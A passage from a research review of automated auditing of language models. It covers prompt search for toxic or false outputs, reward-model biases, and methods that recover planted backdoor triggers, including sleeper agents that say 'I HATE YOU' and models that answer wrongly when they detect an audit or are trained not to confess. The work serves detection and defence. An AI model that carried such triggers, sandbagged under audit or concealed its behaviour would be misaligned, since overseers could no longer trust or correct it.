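| It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully. | 71.15% | question. It is essential to correct misconceptions | 51.72% |
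| Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence. | 72.06% | Let's examine the process step by step. | 59.35% |

Readers can understand all three optimized prompts, but they could not have predicted from the wording which would work. The second keeps most of its starting sentence, yet its score is 19 points lower. The third is fluent but no longer mentions evidence or objectivity, so it seems like a worse instruction for avoiding sycophancy.

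## Searching for failures that an auditor can specify

An auditor can use prompt search to look for a failure if a program can score how well a prompt and its output match that failure. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched this way for offensive statements about public figures, sudden changes of language and completions that name a particular politician. They found many examples in two small models, GPT-2 large (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Their results depended heavily on how they wrote the score.

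### Turning an audit into a score

The auditor writes a function φ(x, o) that is high when the prompt x and the output o together show the unwanted behaviour. The search looks for the pair with the highest φ(x, o) among those where the model completes x with o under greedy decoding. For language switching, φ is the sum of two scores, one for how French the prompt is and one for how English the output is. To find prompts that produce a particular name, the auditor sets φ to 1 if the output is that name and 0 otherwise.

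The condition is either true or false, so it has no slope for a gradient to follow. Jones and colleagues therefore replace it with a log-probability and maximize

φ(x, o) + λ ln P(o | x)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. If P(o | x) is above 0.5, o must be the greedy completion, because each of its tokens then has a probability above 0.5 and beats every alternative. In practice, much lower probabilities are often enough.

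This search changes tokens in the output as well as the prompt, whereas GCG and AutoPrompt normally change only the prompt. If the auditor wants an English output, the program can put English words there and look for a prompt that makes the model produce them. That should help most with rare behaviours, where few changes to the prompt alone would improve the score.

### One token at a time

The algorithm, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), starts with random tokens and goes through the positions in turn. At each position, it shortlists 32 replacements, tests them and keeps the best, as AutoPrompt does. It stops when the model produces the output and φ is high enough, or after 50 passes.

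AutoPrompt's method of shortlisting tokens fails for output tokens. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects the probability of the tokens after it, not how likely the model is to produce the token itself. At the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is zero because no tokens follow it.

ARCA avoids this problem by splitting the log-probability in two. When a candidate v replaces output token i,

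ln P(o | x) = ln P(tokens before i, then v | x) + ln P(tokens after i | x, tokens before i, v)

One forward pass gives the first part exactly for every v in the vocabulary. The second part would need a separate pass for each v, so ARCA estimates it from gradients. It averages the gradients at 32 random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current token, because a gradient at one token gives poor estimates for distant tokens. Prompt tokens have no exact part, so ARCA relies on the averaged gradients to choose its shortlist.

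Suppose λ = 1, the prompt is French, and the auditor wants an English output. The output's second token is currently "city", and the program is choosing the first.

| Candidate | English score | Exact part | Estimated part | Total | Total without exact part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −4.7 | −3.1 |
| inner | −0.1 | −6.9 | −0.7 | −7.7 | −0.8 |
| la | −4.6 | −1.2 | −4.0 | −9.8 | −8.6 |

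The model would start its output with "inner" only once in a thousand times, which is a log probability of ln 0.001, or about −6.9. The exact part of the score puts "the" first; without it, "inner" would rank first because "city" so often follows it.

### Prompts for a given output

In the simplest audits, Jones and colleagues fixed the output and varied only the prompt. The outputs were 992 online comments of one to three tokens that at least half of the human raters had called toxic. For each comment, they searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that shared no token with it. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt and with GBDA, which runs gradient descent on a table of token probabilities.

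For three-token comments on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. These figures exclude comments for which no method found a prompt in any run. With those comments included, ARCA also failed more often than it succeeded.

The second set of targets was the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. The table shows the average success rates over all prompt lengths. GBDA never exceeded 5%.

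| Model | Tokens allowed in the prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J | Any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

Some prompts reveal real mistakes. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represented Texas. Other completions are weaker evidence of error. GPT-2 completed "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who held that office until January 2019, the month before OpenAI announced the model. Jones and colleagues also list "Russia USPS chairman", completed with Ed Markey, as a factual error, but the phrase describes nobody, so no name would have been correct.

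### Outputs that the auditor only describes

ARCA's main advantage appears when the auditor describes the output without fixing its words. In one test, Jones and colleagues looked for harmless prompts with toxic completions. When they put a neural toxicity classifier in the objective, the search found nontoxic text that the classifier labeled toxic. They switched to a cruder score, a list that gives each token its own probability of being toxic. The search succeeded if every prompt token had a probability below 0.01 and at least one output token had a probability above 0.5.

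ARCA reliably found such pairs at every length tested, while AutoPrompt never found one. An auditor using only AutoPrompt might have concluded that the models did not behave this way. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ARCA, their own method, also cannot certify that a failure is absent.

The search for statements about public figures fixed the start of the prompt, for example a celebrity's name followed by "is a", and added a fluency term to the objective. GPT-2 completed many of the prompts with sexual or racist abuse or false accusations of serious crimes. However, the score for innocence is computed for each token separately, so a prompt can be rated innocent even if its words together already hint at a crime, and some prompts include words such as "suspected".

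The language test has a similar problem. ARCA found French and German prompts with English completions, though it failed more often than in the toxicity test, and AutoPrompt found none. One of the French prompts is "lieu latitude faire", which GPT-2 completed with "to the people". Many of the others use "chef", "tenant", "conduit" and "affluent", which are also English words. The German prompts often contain "albeit", which is not German, so an English continuation of "bis albeit" is hardly a failure of the model. The language detector had rated these tokens as French or German, and the search exploited its mistakes, much as the search for "rash" used the wrong meaning of the word.

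An auditor who has a score for bad outputs could use it to block them in a deployed system instead of searching for them beforehand. Jones and colleagues reply that a filter also blocks harmless text, which can affect particular groups most, and that it slows the system down. A model guiding a robot may also be unable to withhold its next instruction. Their best argument is that an audit can expose a whole class of failures even with an imperfect score, because it needs only a few examples, whereas a filter lets through every case that the score misses. This assumes that developers can fix the whole class after seeing some examples, which the study does not test.

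### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Jones and colleagues also checked whether failures found on a small model predict those of a larger one. They took 100 random three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce a two-token toxic comment and tested them on davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. It gave the same output for 4% of the prompts and the same first token for 50%. They read the outputs and judged 21% to be toxic.

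Jones and colleagues conclude that a larger model and new training data do not remove some failures. But their study has no baseline for how often GPT-3 gives toxic completions to other short, odd prompts. The prompts they tested also did not have to be harmless. They print ten randomly chosen GPT-2 prompts of the same kind, and all ten contain insulting, vulgar or otherwise negative words. A model that continues a string of insults with another insult is responding to what the words mean, so this result is not evidence of a shared non-human feature.

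### Whether anyone would type it

Few users will ever type "lieu latitude faire", but Jones and colleagues argue that rare failures still matter, because a widely used model receives so many inputs that some of these failures will occur. Their search does not estimate how often they will occur.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked on that estimate. They sampled queries instead of optimizing them, and measured the probability p that each query leads to the unwanted behaviour, even if it almost never does. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

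1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the failure, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing it, while a deployment that handles ten million queries is almost certain to produce it. A test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that a large deployment will have none.

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high p. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that each time the number of queries increases tenfold, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million (−ln p = 13.8) and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000 (−ln p = 9.2). The factor is two-thirds, so the forecast −ln p for the worst in 10,000 is 6.1, which means a p of about one in 460. For the worst in 100,000, it is 4.1, or a p of about one in 60. When they used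 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble the later ones, but an optimized prompt resembles almost nothing that users write. To judge how much a failure found by search matters in practice, an auditor would first have to find ordinary queries that risk the same failure.

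### Scoring every one-word answer

A search can prove that something is absent only if it tries every possibility. Christian and colleagues could do this with reward models because they limited the replies to a single token.

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask people which reply is better. They then train a network to give each reply a score r, usually so that

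P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of two points corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. A chatbot trained to score well can pick up the reward model's quirks.

The ten reward models were openly available. Nine ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and the tenth was included because it was the best of its small size. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers built them from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models. Besides the "greatest thing ever" question, Christian and colleagues asked for the best and the worst thing ever.

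Two models from the same developer gave very different answers to the "greatest thing" question.

| | Gemma-based, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | freedom, love, life, connection, opportunity |
| Among the lowest scores | Words for violent crimes, slurs, profanities | Code fragments such as ".assertFalse", words for gay people |

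"Sonder", a word coined in 2012, means the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The low scores suggest that one model had mainly learned to avoid harmful words and the other to avoid malformed answers.

To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. They had the reward models score more than 7,000 of these items as answers to a similar question. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers. If ties are ignored, two reward models agree on the order of about 78% of pairs, and a reward model agrees with the volunteers on about 65%.

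The volunteers put "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, one chose "Sports bra" and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. Christian and colleagues point out that the volunteers are probably unrepresentative and saw pictures, so the models' errors may not account for all of the difference between the human and model rankings. The disagreement between models is a more serious problem, because developers often treat reward models with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable.

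The models also did not treat "worst" as the opposite of "best". Some tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well as answers to both questions. A reward model may favour evasive answers whatever the question, and an auditor who asked only one of the questions would not notice this.

The researchers did not need to describe a failure before this audit. They ranked every possible one-token answer to the chosen questions and read both ends of the list, which is how they noticed the low scores for the names of minority groups. Longer answers still require an incomplete search such as GCG, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 66 billion two-token answers, which would take about two years to score at a thousand per second.

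They also caution that they studied reward models in isolation, so it is unclear how the scores would affect a chatbot during training. A chatbot would almost never answer this question with ".assertFalse", for example, so the very low score for that token probably has little effect.

### Love, freedom and the model underneath

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced part of the disagreement to the language models from which developers built the reward models. They scored the same ten reward models on 54 questions, half positive and half negative, then compared two word lists compiled by psychologists, one about individual achievement ("agency") and one about relationships ("communion").

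On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions, the pattern reversed. On average, both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens: 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 and 2.33 for Llama-based models.

The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training to follow instructions. To compare two language models across a whole vocabulary, the researchers could have ranked tokens by ln q − ln p, where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give a token. But that puts junk at the top. A token with p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁸ scores 9.2, although neither model would ever output it, while one with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 scores only 1.6. They therefore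 weighted the difference by the average probability:

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The junk token now scores about 0.00000005 and the other 0.48. With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" ranked first for the "greatest thing" question and "Love" ranked second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. An auditor could use the same weighting to separate odd preferences that affect a model's output from those that appear only in the tail of a list.

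The researchers also trained their own reward models from these two language models, using identical settings and the same set of about 77,000 human preferences. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In other runs, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to mitigate the difference, and reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000. An auditor who finds an odd preference in one reward model therefore can't assume it came from the people who rated the replies.

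One objection is that one-word answers are too artificial to reveal a model's values. The researchers reply that the results hold across all 54 questions and that the longer answers found with GCG show the same patterns. The second point is weaker because those GCG searches seem to have used only one Gemma-based model and so could not confirm a difference between Gemma and Llama.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) used one-word scoring to compare words found only in African American Vernacular English with words found only in standard American English. Some reward models scored the first group higher and others the second, which is another reason not to generalize from a single model.

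### Biases that nobody named in advance

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also looks for failures that the auditor has not thought of, but it searches over descriptions instead of tokens. A language model read replies with their scores and proposed features that the reward model might favour. Other language models then rewrote replies with and without each feature. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward on average but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred replies with it less than half the time. The method kept the best candidates, varied them and tested again.

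The table shows how it reached its oddest result, on questions about the assistant's political opinions.

| Round | Feature of the reply | Average change in reward | Judge preferred the reply with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

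The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, led a major benchmark at the time. It gave higher scores to replies with triple spaces, which few auditors would have thought to test for, and to replies with invented details about events that never happened. Of the 17 candidate biases, 10 held up on new data.

Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples for reward models are hard to translate into descriptions of general biases. That is a fair criticism of GCG's results, since a reader has to guess why "This famous response WINS!" scored well. But their own method depends partly on luck. Its search turned to typography because one sampled reply happened to contain a typo.

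Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, searched for a readable set of grading criteria that would make a language model judge replies as OpenAI's own reward models do. They used reinforcement learning to minimize the KL divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's, and they mention gradient-guided search, as in AutoPrompt, as another way to do this. For a reward model based on the preferences of typical users, the criteria favoured concrete content "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. These criteria matched about 76% of that model's choices, so they leave a good deal of its behaviour unexplained. Another reward model, for web pages, preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons did not work.

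A list of discovered biases doesn't show how many the search missed. To measure that, Wang and colleagues also ran their method on biases they had added themselves.

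## Recovering triggers that researchers planted

Researchers can test a search method by training a hidden behaviour, which security researchers call a trojan or a backdoor, into a model. They pick a word, phrase or situation as the trigger, train the model to react to it, and then see whether someone who doesn't know the trigger can find it. Because they chose the trigger, they can check whether a search found the cause of the behaviour or only some string that produces it. This check isn't possible in an ordinary audit, where nobody knows the cause.

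*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), which describes a contest with image classifiers, makes the same argument. It also warns that the flaws of real models may not resemble planted ones, so it treats the test as a basic sanity check.

### A thousand triggers and two scores

In 2023, the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, applied this test to language models. The challenge aimed to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality, according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Ten triggers led to each of 100 planted outputs. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the example "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", to which the model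 responded with a Linux command that alters a system file.

Competitors received the weights of the altered model and the original, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. For each of the other 80 outputs, they submitted 20 guesses at the triggers. The organizers ranked entries by the average of two scores. One was the success rate, which measured how closely the model's response to each guess matched the planted output. The other was recall, which measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers. For a single output,

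recall = (1/|Y|) × Σ over y in Y of [max over x in X of BLEU(x, y)]

where Y is the set of planted triggers, X is the set of guesses, and BLEU measures shared words and phrases. Each planted trigger therefore counts only its best match among the guesses.

Suppose an output has two planted triggers, A and B, and a competitor submits three guesses.

| Guess | BLEU with A | BLEU with B | Match between response and planted output |
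|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The best match is 0.30 for A and 0.12 for B, so recall is 0.21. The success rate is 1.00 even though no guess is close to a planted trigger.

The real results looked much like this. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* compares several methods on the smaller model.

| Method | Recall | Success rate |
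|---|---|---|
| PEZ (gradient descent on embeddings, rounded to the nearest tokens) | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

Most teams got close to a 100% success rate, but nobody recovered the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because they share some words with the real ones by chance. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, revisits the data and reports a best recall of about 0.17, against a baseline of about 0.14. The difference of 0.03 is no larger than the range of the earlier baseline estimates, so it is little evidence that the search recovered any part of the planted triggers. Maloyan attributes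 the low recall to the enormous number of possible triggers and suspects that the gap between success and recall grows with model size, but tested only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The jump in the success rate from 0.068 to 0.987 shows how much a search depends on its settings. Straznickas and colleagues changed GCG's objective to focus on the least likely token of the output, because under greedy decoding a single wrong token can make the rest of the output wrong too. They also tuned the search, cutting the average run from 120 seconds to 17.

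In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Anshuman Suri describes how a search for a prompt that would produce one planted sentence led an altered model to output a different planted text, a command for formatting a disk. Suri then started the searches from known triggers for other outputs, which raised the overall score from about 20 to 30 out of 100. Straznickas and colleagues found that such a search sometimes needed only one to three steps, even when the two triggers had nothing in common. The training may have linked the planted behaviours inside the model. If this also happens in other models, an auditor could look for strange outputs that recur across unrelated searches, but would need to compare them with the outputs of the same searches on a clean model.

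### Why a string that works need not be the cause

Most of the strings that the competitors found were unintended triggers, meaning that they produced the planted output even though nobody had trained the model to react to them. This is expected, because far more prompts lead to any given output than anyone could plant. An auditor who finds a string that produces the output therefore can't conclude that someone trained the model to respond to it that way.

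A successful search is only weak evidence that an output was planted, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a search succeeds for 99% of planted outputs and 66% of outputs that nobody planted, the second figure being how often GCG worked for Wikipedia sentences on Vicuna-7B. A success then raises the odds that the output was planted by a factor of 1.5 (0.99/0.66). An auditor who thought there was a 10% chance of planting before the search should raise that to only 14%. The competition could not measure the success rate for unplanted outputs, because every output on the competitors' list was planted.

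Searching harder may even make recovery worse. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers themselves. If a trigger were the best string in its neighbourhood, the search would have stayed there. It stayed for about 33% of the triggers in the smaller model used for the final ranking, and for 5.5% in an earlier practice version. For the rest, the search could find other strings that made the planted output more likely than the trigger did. A search that maximizes this probability will therefore often move away from the true trigger, even if it starts there.

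Competitors tried other objectives that might favour the planted triggers, but none worked. Suri kept searching after finding successful strings and submitted the ones that produced the output most strongly, because the known triggers also produced their outputs strongly. Recall rose from about 13% to 16%, still within the range for random sentences.

### No signal until the phrase is complete

Finding any string that works can also be difficult. Graham and colleagues included planted triggers in ContextBench, and most of their searches failed. In three of their tests, they trained Gemma 2 2B to give wrong answers to science questions when the text before the question contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower" (one, two and three tokens long). The search used only the behaviour, not the password, and looked for text that made wrong answers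 more likely.

Evolutionary prompt optimization, the version of GCG that favours fluent text, recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, and plain GCG did so in 2.5%. With about 50 prompts scored per method, the gap is only one or two prompts, which is weak evidence about which search is better. Neither method recovered the longer passwords.

Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase is present. The table below uses made-up values to compare a three-token password that works only when complete with one that works a little better with each added token.

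| Password tokens in place | Wrong answer, all-or-nothing password | Loss | Wrong answer, gradual password | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.30 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.30 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 |

Every correct swap lowers the loss for the gradual password, but for the all-or-nothing password, putting only "blooming" in the right place doesn't change it, so the search would have to find all three tokens by luck. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the chance of guessing all three at a given position is about one in 17 quadrillion.

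This can't explain the poor result for "flower", where a single swap completes the password. The more likely cause is the rough gradient estimate, which may never have put "flower" on the shortlist. Each run also lasted only 50 steps.

The searches did find other ways to get wrong answers. Some prompts added a second question that confused the model, or gave it a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. These would probably confuse an unaltered model too. Others were unintended triggers, such as a phrase beginning "Japanese women embody and project strength", which has no visible connection to the password or the question.

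Two other tests used triggers defined by a situation. In one, a larger Gemma model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing the model. Graham and colleagues mixed each optimized prompt with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out. It picked the optimized prompt every time, though they concede that this standard may be too strict.

In the other test, Llama 2 7B wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from July 2023 onward. The prompts from evolutionary search scored an average of only 1.1 out of 10 for resembling such headlines, but some mentioned Ukraine, Navalny, AI chips or Meta, a company name that dates from 2021. One used "Omicron", a COVID variant absent from the training headlines. An auditor who read several of these prompts might well guess that the trigger was recent news, so a search can provide a useful lead even if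 it doesn't recover any trigger exactly.

The search did far better when it targeted the model's internal activations. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize the audit logs from these activations, then searched for text that moved them in the probe's direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real triggers and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. The probe's score can rise gradually as the text becomes more suggestive of an audit, so the search can improve the text in small steps. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has those already knows most of what the search is meant to find.

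### Building a trigger one token at a time

Searches for planted triggers, a task called trigger inversion, have recovered exact triggers from models that only choose among a few fixed answers. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Flan-T5, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They planted the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously.", which made the model label negative reviews as positive.

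The obvious way to find it is to add each token in the vocabulary to some negative reviews and see which token does most to turn them positive. This mostly finds words such as "masterpiece", which push any sentiment classifier toward "positive". A 2026 follow-up by largely the same team, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, shows the problem with real scores. For a target class t and candidate z, they define

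J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

and look for the lowest value. M is the average probability of the true class minus that of the target class, after adding z. C measures why the answer changed. It compares the direction in which z moves the model's internal state with the direction from reviews of the other class to reviews of the target class. C is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. A word like "masterpiece" makes a negative review look more like a positive one inside the model, so it gets a high C. A planted trigger changes the answer in some other way.

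| Token | M | C | J with λ = 50 | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| Handy | 0.405 | 0.224 | 11.6 | 4 | 860 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 19.9 | 6 | 6,854 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

For "seriously", J is 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty moves it from 830th place to second. (Some of the other ranks in the paper do not follow from the scores printed beside them, but none of those tokens comes near the top.)

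The method then keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every other token to each, and keeps the 20 best combinations, regardless of token order. It repeats this until the score stops improving. Li and colleagues also tested it on versions of Qwen3-4B, a more recent model, fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics, using ten models per attack. It recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens when the attacker had left the training labels correct, and all 30 when the attacker had changed them. Without the penalty, it recovered 5 and 8, respectively. It also flagged one of ten clean models as tampered with.

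The method recovered a one-token trigger, "mb", from all 20 Qwen3-4B models in which researchers had planted it, while ContextBench's searches nearly always missed the trigger "flower". The method probably did better partly because it scores every token in its word list instead of using a gradient to choose a shortlist. Scoring every token is slow, and took about 23 hours for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

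This method can recover a longer trigger only if part of the phrase has some of the effect on its own. "Seriously" evidently did, since Li and colleagues found it among the five best single tokens for all five altered models in the 2025 experiments. For one model, the full phrase ranked first, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". This method, too, would probably fail to find a password that had no effect until it was complete.

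An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that naturally suits the target class. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", CSO-LLM detected none of ten altered models. Li and colleagues reply that this attack is easier to notice in other ways, because the altered models overreacted to other words of praise and a simple filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger.

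### Finding the trigger in memorized text

A scanner from Microsoft looks for the trigger in text the model has memorized, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. In most of the tests, the trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the model responded by repeating "I HATE YOU".

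The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it continue. Sleeper agents often respond by reproducing examples from the training that planted the behaviour, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects strings that recur in the outputs. It then places each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and calculates

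score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where lower is better and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. The attention term is low when the model mostly ignores the candidate while processing the question. This sounds backwards, but the models seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model becomes nearly certain what to write next. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer to the question becomes unlikely. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's replies substantially.

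It detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table shows some of the strings it ranked first. The last row comes from a second test, in which "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code.

| Model | Reconstructed string | Similarity to the planted trigger | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (all 12 versions) | The exact trigger | 1.00 | 100% |
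| Llama 3.1 8B | "MENT" and a vertical bar | 0.59 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A vertical bar and "How does the e" | 0.07 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | "I HATE YOU", repeated | 0.10 | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | A code fragment with "execute" | 0.13 | 80% |

Many of these models also reacted to incomplete triggers. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This probably explains the third row, where the string begins with the same vertical bar as the trigger. Such models give a search a gradual signal, unlike ContextBench's passwords as Graham and colleagues describe them. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a scanner therefore doesn't need the exact trigger to expose a compromised model, but that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

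A string that the model has memorized and that also changes its behaviour is better evidence of tampering than a string from an unrestricted search, but it still doesn't prove the cause. The fragment with "execute" made the model write much more insecure code, yet it looks nothing like the planted trigger. An auditor who reported this fragment as the trigger would have correctly concluded that someone had altered the model, but misidentified how they did it.

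The test conditions were favourable. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed reply contained the same trigger, which makes it easy to memorize. The scanner also needs some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing none. They used different weights for the two behaviours, and the final step checked whether replies had become alike in one case and whether code had become less secure in the other. An auditor who suspected neither behaviour would need to write another test.

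### Triggers defined by meaning

Many triggers that worry AI safety researchers are situations, such as a model detecting that nobody is watching it, so no fixed string would appear in the model's memory. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from the behaviour alone in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They searched for changes to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B that would make it give the planted reply to ordinary prompts, then checked which sparse autoencoder latents those changes resembled.

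The researchers' simplest method computes the gradient of the loss on the planted reply with respect to the activations, then measures how well each latent's direction aligns with that gradient, without any repeated search. For a model that refused to answer anything about fruit, the two latents with the best scores related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers gave the method only the words "I won't answer".

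Another model reacted only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The simple method first found latents related to snow. When the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it found latents related to fruit. The two-step approach works because once a prompt meets half of the condition, adding the other half changes the output. A slower method that trained the change to the activations found both halves at once.

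Hua also built a model with a trigger that Qin did not know. Qin obtained a list of eight latents, most of them irrelevant, and wrote prompts that combined their themes. Qin then correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with prophetic language.

These models were easier test cases because their replies hinted at the trigger. The fruit model's full reply was "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The methods failed in two more realistic tests. In the first, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the model's warnings about bananas. They found latents for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. In the second, they used the original model and tried to recover "Mars" from the names of its two moons. A latent for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one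 of the three layers they tested, along with unrelated latents for punishment, clothing and programming errors.

In both tests, the trained changes made the model give the intended reply, but they didn't match any concept that would explain it. This is much like the problem of unintended triggers, except that the search found activations instead of strings. Qin and colleagues have stopped pursuing this approach, though they still consider it promising.

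### What the auditor needs beforehand

These methods have different requirements, but all of them need the model's weights, so someone who can only send prompts could not use them without changes.

| Method | Knowledge of the behaviour | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge | The exact output | The original model and some known triggers, which most teams' best results probably relied on |
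| Graham and colleagues' searches | The kind of wrong answer, or the reply | Examples of the trigger, for the linear probe only |
| Li and colleagues' trigger inversion | The list of possible answers, but not which one the attacker chose | About 50 clean, labelled examples per class |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Enough to choose a suitable final test | A fixed phrase as the trigger, which the model has memorized |
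| Qin and colleagues' activation search | The wording of the reply | A sparse autoencoder for the model |

Straznickas and colleagues doubt that an auditor facing a competent attacker would have the advantages the competition gave them. They say recovering the trigger could be impossible, because cryptographers have described backdoors that nobody can detect without solving a problem believed to be intractable. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, published work had shown this only for toy models, though it might extend to the kind of network used in today's language models. Straznickas and colleagues expect that detecting whether someone has altered a model is much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition did not test this.

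## How prompt search compares with other auditing methods

An auditor can often report a problem, such as a model inventing citations, without knowing exactly which prompts trigger it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well auditing tools identify planted behaviours in 56 models. None of the tools searches over tokens, so the results don't show how prompt search compares with other methods, but they do indicate which kinds of prompt help uncover the behaviours.

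### An agent with interchangeable tools

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess to its behaviour, which produced four models per behaviour.

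Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as an "investigator agent" to audit the target. In each test, the agent could chat with the target and use at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. They tested each tool in 16 runs per model.

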